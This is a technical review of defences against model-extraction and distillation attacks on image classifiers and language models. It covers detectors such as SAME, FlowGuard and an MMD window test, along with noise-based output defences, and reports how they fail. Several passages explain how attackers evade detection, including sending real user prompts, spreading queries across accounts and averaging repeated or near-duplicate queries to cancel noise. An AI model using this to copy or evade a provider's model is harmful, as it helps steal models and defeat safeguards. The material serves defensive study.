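SAME's alarms are less reliable when attacks are a small share of the traffic. When Xie and colleagues cut attack queries from 90% of the traffic to 1%, SAME's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 89.39% to 86.91%. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged queries are attacks, fell from 95.98% to 50.91%. At the 1% share, the threshold that caught 95% of attacks also flagged 61.2% of ordinary queries. Among 10,000 queries, that means 95 correct alarms and about 6,060 false ones.

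Xie and colleagues also tested each term separately. The full score beat either term alone on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the reconstruction term alone did about as well as the full score. A defender of a very simple classifier might therefore be able to skip training the auxiliary model.

SAME also preserves the victim's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was 83.28% with SAME, 80.83% with outlier exposure, and 80.37% with the ensemble. Training the victim took 170 seconds with SAME and over 1,500 seconds with either alternative, but these times seem to leave out the autoencoder's 500 passes through the training data. SAME also has to run two extra networks, the autoencoder and the auxiliary model, on every query.

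### What SAME requires

SAME requires less than competing detectors, but Xie and colleagues overstate this by calling its requirements minimal. The defender still needs the victim model's training data, output probabilities and architecture, and a company usually has these only for a classifier it built itself.

Some of these requirements may be negotiable:

- *Training data.* The autoencoder only needs to learn what ordinary inputs look like, so a sample of customers' images might do instead. The defender would have to collect that sample and keep attackers' queries out of it. Xie and colleagues used the victim's training set in all their experiments.
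- *Architecture.* Nothing in the formula requires the auxiliary model to copy the victim's design. A different design might disagree with the victim more often on ordinary images, which would raise the false positive rate.
- *Output probabilities.* If the defender sees only the final label, the disagreement term can register only whether the two labels match. It would miss an alteration that shook the victim's confidence without changing its answer.

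A defender who meets none of these conditions could keep only the reconstruction term and train it on a sample of ordinary queries. This defence would be nearly model-independent, but it would let altered images through.

SAME would need more than retraining to work on a language model. Its score compares two short lists of class probabilities, but a chatbot returns paragraphs. A language model's training data is also far too varied for a poorly reconstructed query to show that the sender isn't a customer.

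### Later detectors for images

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich et al., 2026) aims to protect models that detect intrusions in energy networks. These models often return only "attack" or "benign", so the detector ignores their output and scores each query only by how probable it is, given a sample of legitimate data.

It uses a *normalising flow*, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data through a smooth, reversible motion. To score a query x, the detector runs the motion backwards and finds the noise point z₀ from which x would have come. The log-likelihood is

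log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z) dt

where p₀ is the noise distribution and f is the learned velocity of the motion. The integral corrects for how much the motion stretches or squeezes space along the way. The detector blocks the query if log p(x) falls below a threshold chosen from legitimate data.

FlowGuard was tested on CIFAR-10, although this is not its intended use. It caught 96.5% of the queries from the data-free attack MAZE and all of those from DisGUIDE, another data-free attack, with a false positive rate of 17%. These rates stayed the same when the attack was spread over 100 clients. PRADA, which judges each client's queries together, caught 84% of MAZE queries with no false positives when they all came from one client, but none when the attack was spread out. Each test was run only once, on 200 attack queries and 200 ordinary images, so small differences mean little.

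FlowGuard's AUROC against DisGUIDE was 1.000, so some threshold would have caught every DisGUIDE query with no false alarms. But the threshold that Schwarzer and colleagues chose flagged 34 of the 200 ordinary images. Setting a good threshold without seeing an attack is evidently hard, even when the score separates attack queries from ordinary images very well. Likelihood can also mislead, because models of this type sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than their training data.

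Schwarzer and colleagues did not compare FlowGuard with SAME, so the best evidence for SAME still seems to be its own paper. They also did not test Knockoff Nets or JBDA, the attacks against which SAME did worst on CIFAR-10. Success against data-free attacks may not last. *DiMEx* (2026) presents a data-free attack that uses a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators, to help generate its queries. Its queries could look much more like real photographs than MAZE's do.

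To counter that attack, *DiMEx* revives the ensemble idea in a form that needs no sample outliers. The defender trains several small models on different parts of the victim's training data and counts how many agree with the victim about a query:

C(x) = (number of small models that choose the victim's label) / (number of small models)

A low value suggests a query made to probe this particular victim. But the proposal combines this score with a check for patterns across sequences of queries, so the complete defence has to keep track of more than one query.

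### Scoring single prompts

Text is a harder test because extraction prompts often come from ordinary sources. Liu and colleagues studied attacks that used sentences from Wikipedia, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions. They tried two established anomaly scores on individual prompts.

*DATE* trains a language model on ordinary text to spot words that someone has swapped, and scores a new prompt by how out of place its words seem. *Mahalanobis distance* turns the prompt into a vector z and measures how far that lies from the average ordinary prompt μ:

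d(z)² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how ordinary prompts vary, so a large deviation counts for less in a direction where customers' prompts also vary widely.

| Score | AUROC in its original tests | AUROC on single extraction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DATE | 69.7 to 95.9% | 49.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.6 to 99.8% | 70.1% |

DATE did no better than chance at distinguishing attack prompts from ordinary ones. Mahalanobis distance did better, with an AUROC of 70.1%, but still not well enough to act on. If the scores of attack prompts and ordinary prompts followed normal distributions with equal variance, it would catch about 6% of attack prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

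The original tests measured whether a score could detect news on an unfamiliar topic or a request that a digital assistant was not built to handle. Detecting extraction prompts is harder because they may be on a familiar topic and well within the model's intended use.

Some extraction prompts may even look too normal. Liu and colleagues also averaged the DATE scores over batches of queries and raised an alarm only when the average was unusually high. This caught 64.3% of batches made up entirely of attack queries. Raising the alarm for unusually low averages as well caught 98.0%, perhaps because edited sentences from Wikipedia are tidier than what customers type. A detector of single prompts would have trouble using low scores, because flagging tidy writing would penalise customers who write well.

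A filter trained to recognise typical extraction prompts still requires the defender to guess what the attacker's data will look like. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) planted distillation campaigns in real chat traffic and tested a classifier that tells prompts from training datasets apart from ordinary chat. Although the classifier was given groups of accounts that another detector had already picked out, it caught nothing at a 1% false alarm rate.

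Khilar also found that detection did not depend on prompts being machine-written. The study's main detector, which looks for accounts whose queries move together, caught campaigns built from human-written maths questions in 94% of weeks and campaigns of generated ones in 79%. It was just as likely to raise an alarm when a few accounts ran a standard maths benchmark, as a customer comparing models might. If a distiller and an honest customer send the same question, no score based on the text alone can tell them apart.

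A filter for fixed wording, like the instruction in Alibaba's requests, can still catch careless attackers, but attackers can easily evade it by rewording their prompts.

A score that is nearly useless on one prompt may still be informative over many. Suppose attack prompts score higher than ordinary ones by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The AUROC for single prompts would be about 53%. Averaging 1,500 independent scores reduces the random variation by a factor of √1,500, or about 39, so the same difference becomes almost four standard deviations and the AUROC rises above 99%. This assumes that the attacker sent all 1,500 prompts and that ordinary traffic does not drift, and neither assumption is safe on a busy service.

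## Testing a window of current traffic as a whole

A window test compares all the queries in a traffic window with a benign reference set, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. Unlike averaging a score over many prompts, it does not require the defender to already have a score that tends to differ for attack prompts.

Suppose 2% of the ordinary prompts on a service ask for a step-by-step data analysis. A window of 1,500 ordinary prompts would contain about 30 such requests, usually between 20 and 40. If 75 of the 1,500 prompts instead come from an attacker and all ask for data analysis, the total rises to about 104. Each of the attacker's prompts is as plausible as a customer's, but ordinary traffic would almost never contain so many of these requests in one window by chance.

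Defenders rarely know which kind of prompt to count, as the one in this example does, so a useful test has to detect an excess of any kind of prompt. The detector Liu and colleagues proposed in June 2026 does this with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two samples are. According to *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020), MMD with suitable settings is a true distance, so it is zero only when the two underlying distributions are identical.

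### How the MMD detector works

The detector first turns every query into a vector with a sentence encoder, a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. Liu and colleagues used a small public encoder unrelated to the victim model.

It then measures the similarity of any two queries x and y with a *kernel*:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Liu and colleagues started from the median distance between ordinary queries and averaged four kernels, with half, one, two and four times that bandwidth, so that the result would not depend on a single choice of σ.

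To test a window of n queries y₁ … yₙ, the detector draws n ordinary queries x₁ … xₙ from the reference set and computes

MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/n² · Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

In words, this is the average similarity within the reference batch, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both come from the same source, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

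Suppose, for illustration, that two ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.40, two attack queries 0.70, and an attack query and an ordinary one 0.20. A window made up entirely of attack queries gives 0.40 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.70. If only a tenth of the window is attack traffic, the average similarity is 0.367 within the window and 0.38 between the window and the reference. The result is then 0.40 + 0.367 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.007, a hundredth of the value for the all-attack window.

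A single reference batch might be unusual by chance, so the detector repeats the comparison with 20 batches and uses the average result as the window's score.

The defender sets the alarm threshold from ordinary traffic alone, without examples of attacks. There is no simple formula for how much MMD varies by chance, and *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) notes that users typically have to estimate this by computationally intensive resampling. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of batches from the reference set, computed MMD² for each pair, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values.

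Far fewer than 5% of ordinary windows caused false alarms, even though the threshold was set at the 95th percentile. The threshold comes from single comparisons, while a window's score is an average of 20, which varies less. If the 20 batches were independent, averaging would cut the random spread almost in half. The test results fit this explanation, with a false positive rate of 5.3% for one reference batch per window and 0.3% for 20. Five batches also gave 0.3% and took less time. An operator who computes the threshold from averaged scores instead should expect a higher false alarm rate than the published one, and better detection of small attacks.

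The detector needs only the vectors of its benign reference set, so an operator could delete the original text after encoding it. The vectors may still reveal some of what people wrote, and without the text the operator cannot switch to a better encoder later.

### Detection on fourteen pairs of attack and service

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs, each combining queries from an extraction attack with ordinary queries for the service under attack. The ordinary queries included film reviews, news articles, yes/no questions and medical questions that people had asked a chatbot.

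For each pair, 80% of the ordinary queries formed the reference set and the rest supplied ordinary traffic for the tests. The researchers built 50 windows of 1,500 queries at each attacker share and repeated everything three times.

| Attacker share | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% (false positives) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

The false positive rate is about six in 2,100 ordinary windows. A service with a million queries a day fills 667 such windows, so it would get about two false alarms a day if its traffic resembled the test data.

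At a 5% share, the detection rate averaged 59.0% but varied widely between attacks. The detector flagged every window when the attack wrapped reading-comprehension questions in a template, but only 4% of windows in the two hardest cases. Four of the services faced two versions of the same attack, one using random words and the other using real sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the detection rates at a 5% share.

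| Ordinary queries | Random words | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88.0% | 52.7% |
| Sentence pairs for a logic task | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Reading-comprehension questions | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| Yes/no questions | 90.7% | 4.0% |

Real sentences were harder to detect in every case, and hardest when the service's normal input also drew on Wikipedia. Even when Wikipedia sentences made up 10% of a window, the detector flagged only 60.7% of windows for the reading-comprehension service and 51.3% for the yes/no service.

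Some results also varied a lot between repetitions. For the attack that sent medical questions, the detection rate at a 5% share averaged 46.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points. The outcome apparently depended heavily on which ordinary queries were in the reference set, so an operator should repeat the calibration with several random splits before trusting it.

A simpler test sometimes did better than MMD. It averages the Mahalanobis distance of every query in the window from the centre of ordinary traffic. On a news classifier, at a 5% share, it caught 98.7% of attack windows and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary ones, while MMD caught 28.0% of attack windows. But the simpler test's false positive rate across all 14 pairs was 14.2%. On the medical service, it seems to have flagged every ordinary window in one run and none in the other two. A defender with a narrow,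 stable service could try both tests and keep the simpler one if its false alarms stay low.

The choice of encoder also affects detection when the attacker share is small. Across five public encoders, the detection rate at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.7%.

### Why small shares need large windows

In the invented example, the signal appeared to fall with the square of the attacker share. This holds in general because MMD measures the distance between two averages. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) defines MMD as the distance between two "mean embeddings", the average positions of two distributions after the kernel maps them into a larger space.

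Let μ_b be the average position of benign traffic and μ_a that of attack traffic, and let D² be the squared distance between them. A window with attacker share r has the average position

(1 − r)·μ_b + r·μ_a = μ_b + r·(μ_a − μ_b)

The window has moved a fraction r of the way from benign to attack traffic, so its distance from benign traffic is rD, and the squared distance is r²D².

The detector has to distinguish this signal from random variation. Most averages over n queries have an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When both samples come from the same distribution, though, that part of the error in MMD² disappears. What remains is, for large samples, a weighted sum of shifted chi-squared variables, as *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025) explains, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The detector therefore needs roughly

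r²D² > K/n, or equivalently r²n > K/D²

where K depends on the threshold and on how varied ordinary traffic is. If the attacker halves its share, r² falls to a quarter, so the defender needs a window about four times as large.

This rule fits the results Liu and colleagues got when they tested different window sizes, though they did not derive it. The table lists those results in order of r²n.

| Window size | Attacker share | Attack queries in the window | r²n | Windows flagged |
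|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 15 | 93.6% |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 | nearly 100% |

Detection rises steadily with r²n, even though the rows mix large and small windows. The detection rate at a 5% share in 1,500-query windows is 74.4% here, compared with 59.0% in the main results, because this test used only five of the 14 pairs.

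For smaller attacks, the rule implies that a defender would need roughly 6,000 queries to match the 74.4% in the table if the attacker's share of traffic is 2.5%, 37,500 if it is 1% and 3.75 million if it is 0.1%. A service with a million queries a day would fill those windows in about nine minutes, 54 minutes and nearly four days. By then the attacker would have sent 150, 375 or 3,750 queries, which is not many for a campaign against a language model.

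The statistic compares every query with every other, so computing time grows with the square of the window size, n, as *B-tests* (2013) notes. A 37,500-query window takes 625 times as many comparisons as one of 1,500. That is practical for an occasional test, since the whole process took Liu and colleagues about 1.3 seconds per 1,500-query window, but a window of 3.75 million queries would need a different method. *B-tests* also describes a faster version that averages over separate pairs of queries. Its error shrinks only as 1/√n, however, so detecting half the attacker share would require a window 16 times as large.

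Splitting the traffic by endpoint may be a better way to increase the attacker's share of a window. Suppose an attack makes up 2% of all queries, but all of it goes to a coding endpoint that handles a fifth of the traffic. The attacker's share on that endpoint is then 10%. A window of 1,500 coding queries fills after the service has received 7,500 queries, while an unsplit window would need 37,500 to be equally sensitive. Each request shows its endpoint, so splitting requires no user history. But each endpoint needs its own reference set, and running more tests produces more false alarms.

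### Attack traffic in the reference set

So far the reference set has contained only ordinary queries. An operator who collects a reference set from live traffic cannot be sure that all its queries are ordinary, because an extraction campaign may already be running.

If a fraction c of the reference set is attack traffic, the reference average also moves towards the attack, by a fraction c of the distance. The gap between window and reference is then r − c, and the signal becomes

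(r − c)²D²

Under this formula, the detector should miss an attack that makes up the same share of the window as of the reference set, because the gap is zero. If the reference set is contaminated, the detector should also flag clean windows, because they differ from it.

Liu and colleagues tested contamination of 1%, 5% and 10%. The table groups their results by the size of the gap. In each pair of percentages, the first is the attack's share of the reference set and the second is its share of the window.

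| Gap | Reference and window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% and 0% | 1.1% |
| 0 points | 5% and 5% | 0.3% |
| 0 points | 10% and 10% | 0.0% |
| 1 point | 1% and 0% | 1.1% |
| 4 points | 1% and 5% | 31.0% |
| 5 points | 0% and 5% | 59.7% |
| 5 points | 5% and 0% | 62.7% |
| 5 points | 5% and 10% | 57.4% |
| 5 points | 10% and 5% | 62.6% |
| 9 points | 1% and 10% | 88.6% |
| 10 points | 0% and 10% | 90.0% |
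| 10 points | 10% and 0% | 93.9% |

The results match the formula closely. All four cases with a gap of five points had detection rates near 60%, whether the extra attack traffic was in the window or in the reference set. The results come from a single run averaged over the 14 pairs, so the close match may be partly due to chance, but the pattern is hard to explain without the formula.

The second prediction may confuse an operator more than the first. Suppose a steady campaign makes up 5% of traffic while the operator collects the reference set. The detector raises no alarms while the campaign continues at that level. When the campaign ends, 62.7% of clean windows trigger alarms, and the operator starts investigating ordinary customers. A burst of alarms that begins when suspicious traffic falls, or just after a new reference set goes live, may therefore indicate a problem with the reference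 set.

Light contamination does less harm. At 1% contamination, the false positive rate was unchanged. Detection fell only from 90.0% to 88.6% when attack queries made up 10% of the window, but from 59.7% to 31.0% when they made up 5%. Windows made up entirely of attack queries were caught every time, at every contamination level tested.

### Drift in ordinary traffic

Ordinary traffic also changes over time, for example when students return from holiday or a customer launches a product. Liu and colleagues list this drift as a limitation of their detector, but their main tests don't include it, because they drew the reference set and the ordinary test windows at random from the same dataset.

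The contamination results suggest how much harm drift could do. A clean window tested against a reference with 5% attack traffic differs from that reference as much as a window would if 5% of customers had switched to an equally distinctive new kind of request. The detector flagged about 60% of windows with a gap of that size. It cannot distinguish new requests sent by a distiller from those sent by a school that has just adopted the service.

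Larger windows make false alarms from changes in ordinary traffic more likely. If ordinary traffic has moved a distance δ from the reference set, clean windows score about δ² regardless of the number of queries n, while the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a large enough window, even a slight change in what customers ask will set off the alarm almost every time.

This limits what very large services can gain from their volume. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's campaign against Claude averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day from April to June 2026. That would be 0.064% of traffic on an imaginary service with a billion queries a day. By the r²n rule, a window of about nine million queries, which the service would receive in 13 minutes, would usually be enough to detect the campaign. But any change in ordinary use that moved the average as much as the campaign did would look the same,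 and ordinary use surely moves it more than that between morning and evening.

Khilar measured the effect of drift by running the MMD test on 24 weeks of WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. The threshold came from earlier weeks and should have produced false alarms in 1% of clean weeks. The actual rate was 11.6%, which would mean about six false alarms a year for an operator who tests once a week.

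Each campaign that Khilar planted in this traffic ran from 50 accounts, which made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in a window. Each of these accounts sent as many queries as a typical user. Khilar counted a detection only if the test raised an alarm with the campaign present and none without it.

| Campaign | Weeks in which MMD detected it |
|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 60% |
| Generated coding tasks | 32% |
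| Real user prompts on a narrow topic | 27% |
| Generated instructions on many topics | 1% |
| Random real user prompts | 1% |

These rates are much lower than those of Liu and colleagues, who caught every attack at a share of 25%. False alarms account for little of the difference, since MMD still caught only 58% of the maths campaigns with a threshold chosen afterwards to give exactly 1% false alarms. Week-to-week changes in real traffic were large enough to hide many attacks. WildChat is small-scale consumer traffic, so a company's API traffic might be steadier, but these results are probably a better guide to a general chatbot than tests on a single dataset.

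Khilar also found that thresholds based on random samples are too low. Ordinary queries arrive in clusters, for example when a class faces the same homework deadline or a company's script sends hundreds of similar prompts. Random sampling scatters these clusters across many batches, so the batches look more alike than real windows do. An operator can reduce this error by storing past windows whole and comparing them with each other. In Khilar's test, however, thresholds set from whole weeks were not enough to fix MMD.

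Khilar found no detector of any kind that combined a low false alarm rate with useful detection at attacker shares between 0.4% and 2.5%. Yet under the r²n rule, 6,000 queries should be enough for a 2.5% share, so the rule's figures are best treated as minimum window sizes for perfectly stable traffic.

Refreshing the reference set often reduces drift but increases the risk of contamination. If last month's traffic becomes the new reference, so does any attack in it, which an attacker can exploit by increasing volume slowly. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a trusted starting sample and controlling later updates. One way to control updates is to run the MMD test between the old reference set and the proposed new one. If the score is high, someone should review the changed queries before the new set goes live.

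### A benchmark with short windows

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested the MMD detector on attacks against language models. Two of the detector's designers took part, so the reported failures are unlikely to come from a careless implementation.

The benchmark covers six attacks and ten defences, and follows each extraction from the attacker's choice of queries to the evaluation of the finished surrogate. Three of the defences inspect queries, three alter the answers to make them less useful for training, three hide a traceable signal in the answers, and one checks whether a finished model was copied from the victim. Each comparison uses the same victim, starting model for the surrogate and number of queries, so differences in the results come from the attack or defence being tested.

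The defence tests used a budget of 1,000 queries, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim and Qwen2.5-7B as the starting point for the surrogate. Both models date from 2024, but their age matters little for the query detectors, which analyse only the attacker's queries.

The researchers tested the query detectors on two attacks with very different queries. SeqKD takes its prompts from a fixed pool and trains the surrogate directly on the victim's answers. Real user prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations make up 80% of the pool, and the rest are questions from eleven public datasets on subjects such as maths, science and common sense. QEDKS, which also supplied the medical queries in the detector's original tests, generates its own prompts. It started from three seed queries, created 498 more from templates, and used the victim's answers to write 499 follow-up questions.

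Each detector tested batches of 50 queries. Two of the detectors in the table, SEAT and PRADA, were designed to test accounts. SEAT looks for unusual numbers of similar queries.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 (5%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

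MMD and SEAT caught all of the QEDKS traffic and almost none of the SeqKD traffic. The false positive rates are weak evidence because only four ordinary batches remained after calibration. A detector that wrongly flags half of all ordinary batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

The detector must have failed on SeqKD mainly because SeqKD's queries lie close to ordinary traffic, which makes D² small. The window held only 50 queries, compared with the default of 1,500, but every query in an attack batch came from the attacker. The share r is therefore 1 and r²n is 50, twice the value at which the detector caught nearly everything in the earlier window-size tests. Fifty queries should have been enough to detect an attack as distinctive as the ones in those tests, and they were enough for QEDKS.

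A larger window might still have helped. If the benchmark's ordinary traffic resembled everyday chat, only the 20% of SeqKD's prompts that came from datasets would stand out, and the batch would behave like a mixed window with an attacker share of 20%. In a batch of 50, r²n would be only 2, which falls between the values that gave detection rates of 4.8% and 74.4% in the earlier tests. In a window of 1,500 it would be 60, easily enough for detection if the dataset questions were as distinctive as the earlier attacks. They are probably less distinctive, because they come from eleven different sources. If the ordinary traffic contained the same mix of chat and test questions, no window would be large enough to detect the attack.

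The benchmark used only 1,000 ordinary queries in total, too few to show whether detection of SeqKD rises with n or stays near zero. A rerun with windows of several sizes and tens of thousands of ordinary queries would answer this.

An attacker could remove this weakness by dropping the dataset questions and sending only real users' prompts. In Khilar's test, MMD detected random real prompts in 1% of weeks, which suggests that this would work. A company that relays its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, already has such prompts. If they have the same distribution as the victim's ordinary traffic, D² is zero and a window test can't detect them, however large the window.

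Natural prompts may be less useful for training, though. Before the researchers applied any defence to the answers, the surrogate from SeqKD, the attack that escaped detection, scored 57.6% on average across six public tests, while the QEDKS surrogate scored 63.3%. With only two attacks to compare, that could be a coincidence, and a distiller who can send natural prompts without being noticed can also send many more of them.

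## Limiting what every answer gives away

An attacker who sends only real users' prompts can evade both single-query scores and window tests, but the provider can still make its answers less useful for training by changing or shortening them. These defences apply to every answer, so they also affect honest customers.

Such a defence is worth having only if it harms the surrogate more than it harms customers. This is hard to achieve because a customer relies on one answer at a time, while a surrogate learns from thousands, and errors in different directions tend to cancel out during training. In several published tests, the surrogate ended up more accurate than the altered answers it learned from.

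### Rounding, top-k scores and bare labels

The simplest approach is to return less detail. Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into four topics and gives one article these probabilities: politics 0.6312, business 0.2871, sport 0.0604 and science 0.0213.

| Output | What the API returns | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | all four numbers | nothing |
| Rounded to one decimal | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 | fine thresholds and the order of close classes |
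| Top two scores | politics 0.6312, business 0.2871 | any information about the other topics |
| Label only | politics | any sign that the model was unsure |

Losing the scores can matter a lot. A newsroom that sends every article scoring below 0.7 to a human editor could no longer do so if it received only labels.

Rounding also hinders attacks, such as data-free model extraction, that change an input slightly and measure how the probabilities change. A change of 0.01 usually disappears when the API rounds to one decimal. But rounded and top-k scores nearly always reveal the most probable class, so neither can protect the model much better than returning only the label.

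How much protection a model gains from returning only a label instead of exact scores depends on the model. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) note in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* that an attacker can recover a generalised linear model with p features from p exact scores by solving a system of equations. A label shows only which side of a boundary an input falls on, so the attacker has to search for the boundary, but the search can still be quick. If the model depends on a single number and changes its answer at some threshold, ten well-chosen queries narrow the threshold to about a thousandth of the range.

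Neural networks take far more queries to copy, with or without scores, and labels alone are often enough. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran two data-free attacks on undefended image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used full scores produced a surrogate with 87.4% accuracy from 20 million queries, and a label-only attack reached 84.7% from 8 million. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes rather than 10, the label-only attack did better, reaching 72.6% from 10 million queries against 58.7% from 200 million. The attacks also generate their images differently, so these results do not isolate the value of the scores. But they show that a model can be copied through a label-only API, which fits the finding by Juuti and colleagues (2018) that probabilities barely helped the attacker.

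### Random noise and repeated queries

A provider who wants to keep returning scores can add random noise to them. Suppose the true probability is 0.70 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that one answer reads 0.58 and the next 0.79. An attacker can send the same query M times and average the answers, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of

σ / √M

With 25 repeats, the noise falls from 0.1 to 0.1/5 = 0.02. A stateless defence cannot notice the repeats.

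In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their defence, which adds noise to a classifier's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. They set the noise so that a CIFAR-100 classifier kept 75% of its normal accuracy, then trained surrogates on averaged answers. Without any defence, the surrogate reached 60.5%.

| Repeats of each query | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|
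| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 60.4% |

Sixteen repeats undid almost all of the damage but took sixteen times as many queries. Wang and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no way of combining repeats does better than averaging. To reduce the noise variance from v to v′, the attacker needs at least v/v′ repeats, which in the example above is 0.01/0.0004 = 25.

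Returning only labels does not change this much. When noise cut label accuracy to about 47%, a surrogate trained on one label per image reached 44.9% accuracy. A majority vote over 64 repeats raised that to 56.0%.

The provider can make exact repeats useless by computing the noise from the input itself:

1. Put the query into a standard form, for instance by removing extra spaces.
2. Combine it with a secret key in a cryptographic hash function, which turns the two into a number that nobody without the key can predict.
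3. Use that number to start the random number generator that produces the noise.

If the provider generates the noise from the query and a key, the same query gets the same noise every time, and the provider stores only the key. In the test by Wang and colleagues, a surrogate trained on 16 repeats of each query scored 50.3%, no better than a surrogate trained on one. The key has to be the same on every server and should change rarely, because each new key gives the attacker different noise for the same query.

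Small edits get around noise that is derived from a hash of the query. Changing one pixel or rephrasing a sentence produces a different hash, and therefore new noise, but barely changes the model's true answer. An attacker can average over 25 near-copies of an image almost as well as over 25 repeats. Many attackers don't need to do this deliberately, because a surrogate trained on thousands of related images fits the pattern they share, and the independent errors largely cancel.

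### What the theory of noisy answers says

Noise would survive averaging better if similar inputs got similar errors. For M answers whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the standard deviation of the average is

σ · √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

If the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors on similar queries have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the answers to 25 such queries reduces the noise only to 0.072, compared with 0.02 if the errors were independent.

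*Model Privacy* (2025) supports this idea with a formal analysis. It finds that independent noise is often not enough to prevent extraction, and that noise with long-range correlation can slow the attacker's learning. If the attacker submits queries in a batch, the defender can sort the inputs by value and give neighbours related errors. If the attacker sends queries one at a time and expects immediate answers, which most APIs give, the defender in this analysis can correlate the noise only in order of arrival, and the attacker may learn faster. Correlating noise by arrival also requires the defender to remember something about the noise it has already added, although not the queries.

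In their earlier work, Xian and colleagues studied how much an attacker must lose when customers lose a given amount. They measured customers' losses using the *server's utility*, which for a classifier is the fraction of customers' answers that the defence leaves unchanged. They measured the attacker's losses using the *adversary's utility*, which is the surrogate's agreement with the undefended model.

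Their main theorem concerns a defence that replaces the labels of some inputs with coin tosses. Suppose the provider does this in a region that contains 10% of all queries. Half of those labels will be wrong, so customers get the right label 95% of the time. The attacker sees only random labels in that region, so the real model and one that gives the opposite label throughout the region fit the data equally well. An attacker who guesses between them gets a surrogate that agrees with the real model on either 100% or 90% of queries. The attacker and the customers therefore both lose an average of 5 percentage points.

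The theorem assumes that the second model exists and that the attacker picks whichever model makes the fewest errors on the collected answers. It also assumes a fair coin, because if the correct label came up even slightly more than half the time, a majority vote over enough queries would find it.

Altering a model's answers can reduce the accuracy of an attacker's surrogate by more or less than it reduces the accuracy of the answers themselves. Xian and colleagues give two examples that distort the output of a simple linear classifier. In the first, the attacker's queries fell evenly on both sides of the classifier's boundary, and the surrogate matched the real classifier more often (92%) than the altered answers did (86%). In the second, most queries fell on one side, and the surrogate matched the real classifier less often (90%) than the altered answers did (98%).

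For language models, *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* derives a minimum error for the surrogate from the number of queries and the size of the random changes to the model's outputs. Besides such a bound, a provider needs to know how much the same changes degrade the answers its customers get.

These results suggest that a provider might gain an advantage by adding errors to answers for the kinds of queries that only attackers send, or by removing a part of the answer that only attackers need. Adding noise equally to every answer doesn't target attackers in either way.

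### Setting the noise with Caliber

The same amount of noise can ruin one classifier and barely affect another. Caliber's main contribution is a way to choose the right amount. It depends on the *margin*, the difference between the two highest logits for an input. If there are only two classes and the margin is g, noise with standard deviation σ leaves the predicted label unchanged with probability

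Φ(g / (√2 · σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 2 and σ = 1, the label survives about 92% of the time, and with σ = 2 about 76%.

Wang and colleagues take the median margin S over a validation set and express the noise as v = σ²/S². On this scale, different models lose accuracy along similar curves:

A(v) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v/v₅₀)^p)

A(v) is 1 at the model's normal accuracy and 0 at the accuracy of random guessing. The constant v₅₀ is the noise level at which the model loses about half its advantage over guessing, p sets how steeply the curve falls, and c is the small advantage that remains under heavy noise. The provider fits these constants once and then solves for the noise that gives the accuracy it wants. For example, if S is 3.5, v₅₀ is 1, p is 2 and c is 0, keeping 75% of the advantage requires v = 0.58, or a standard deviation of about 2.7.

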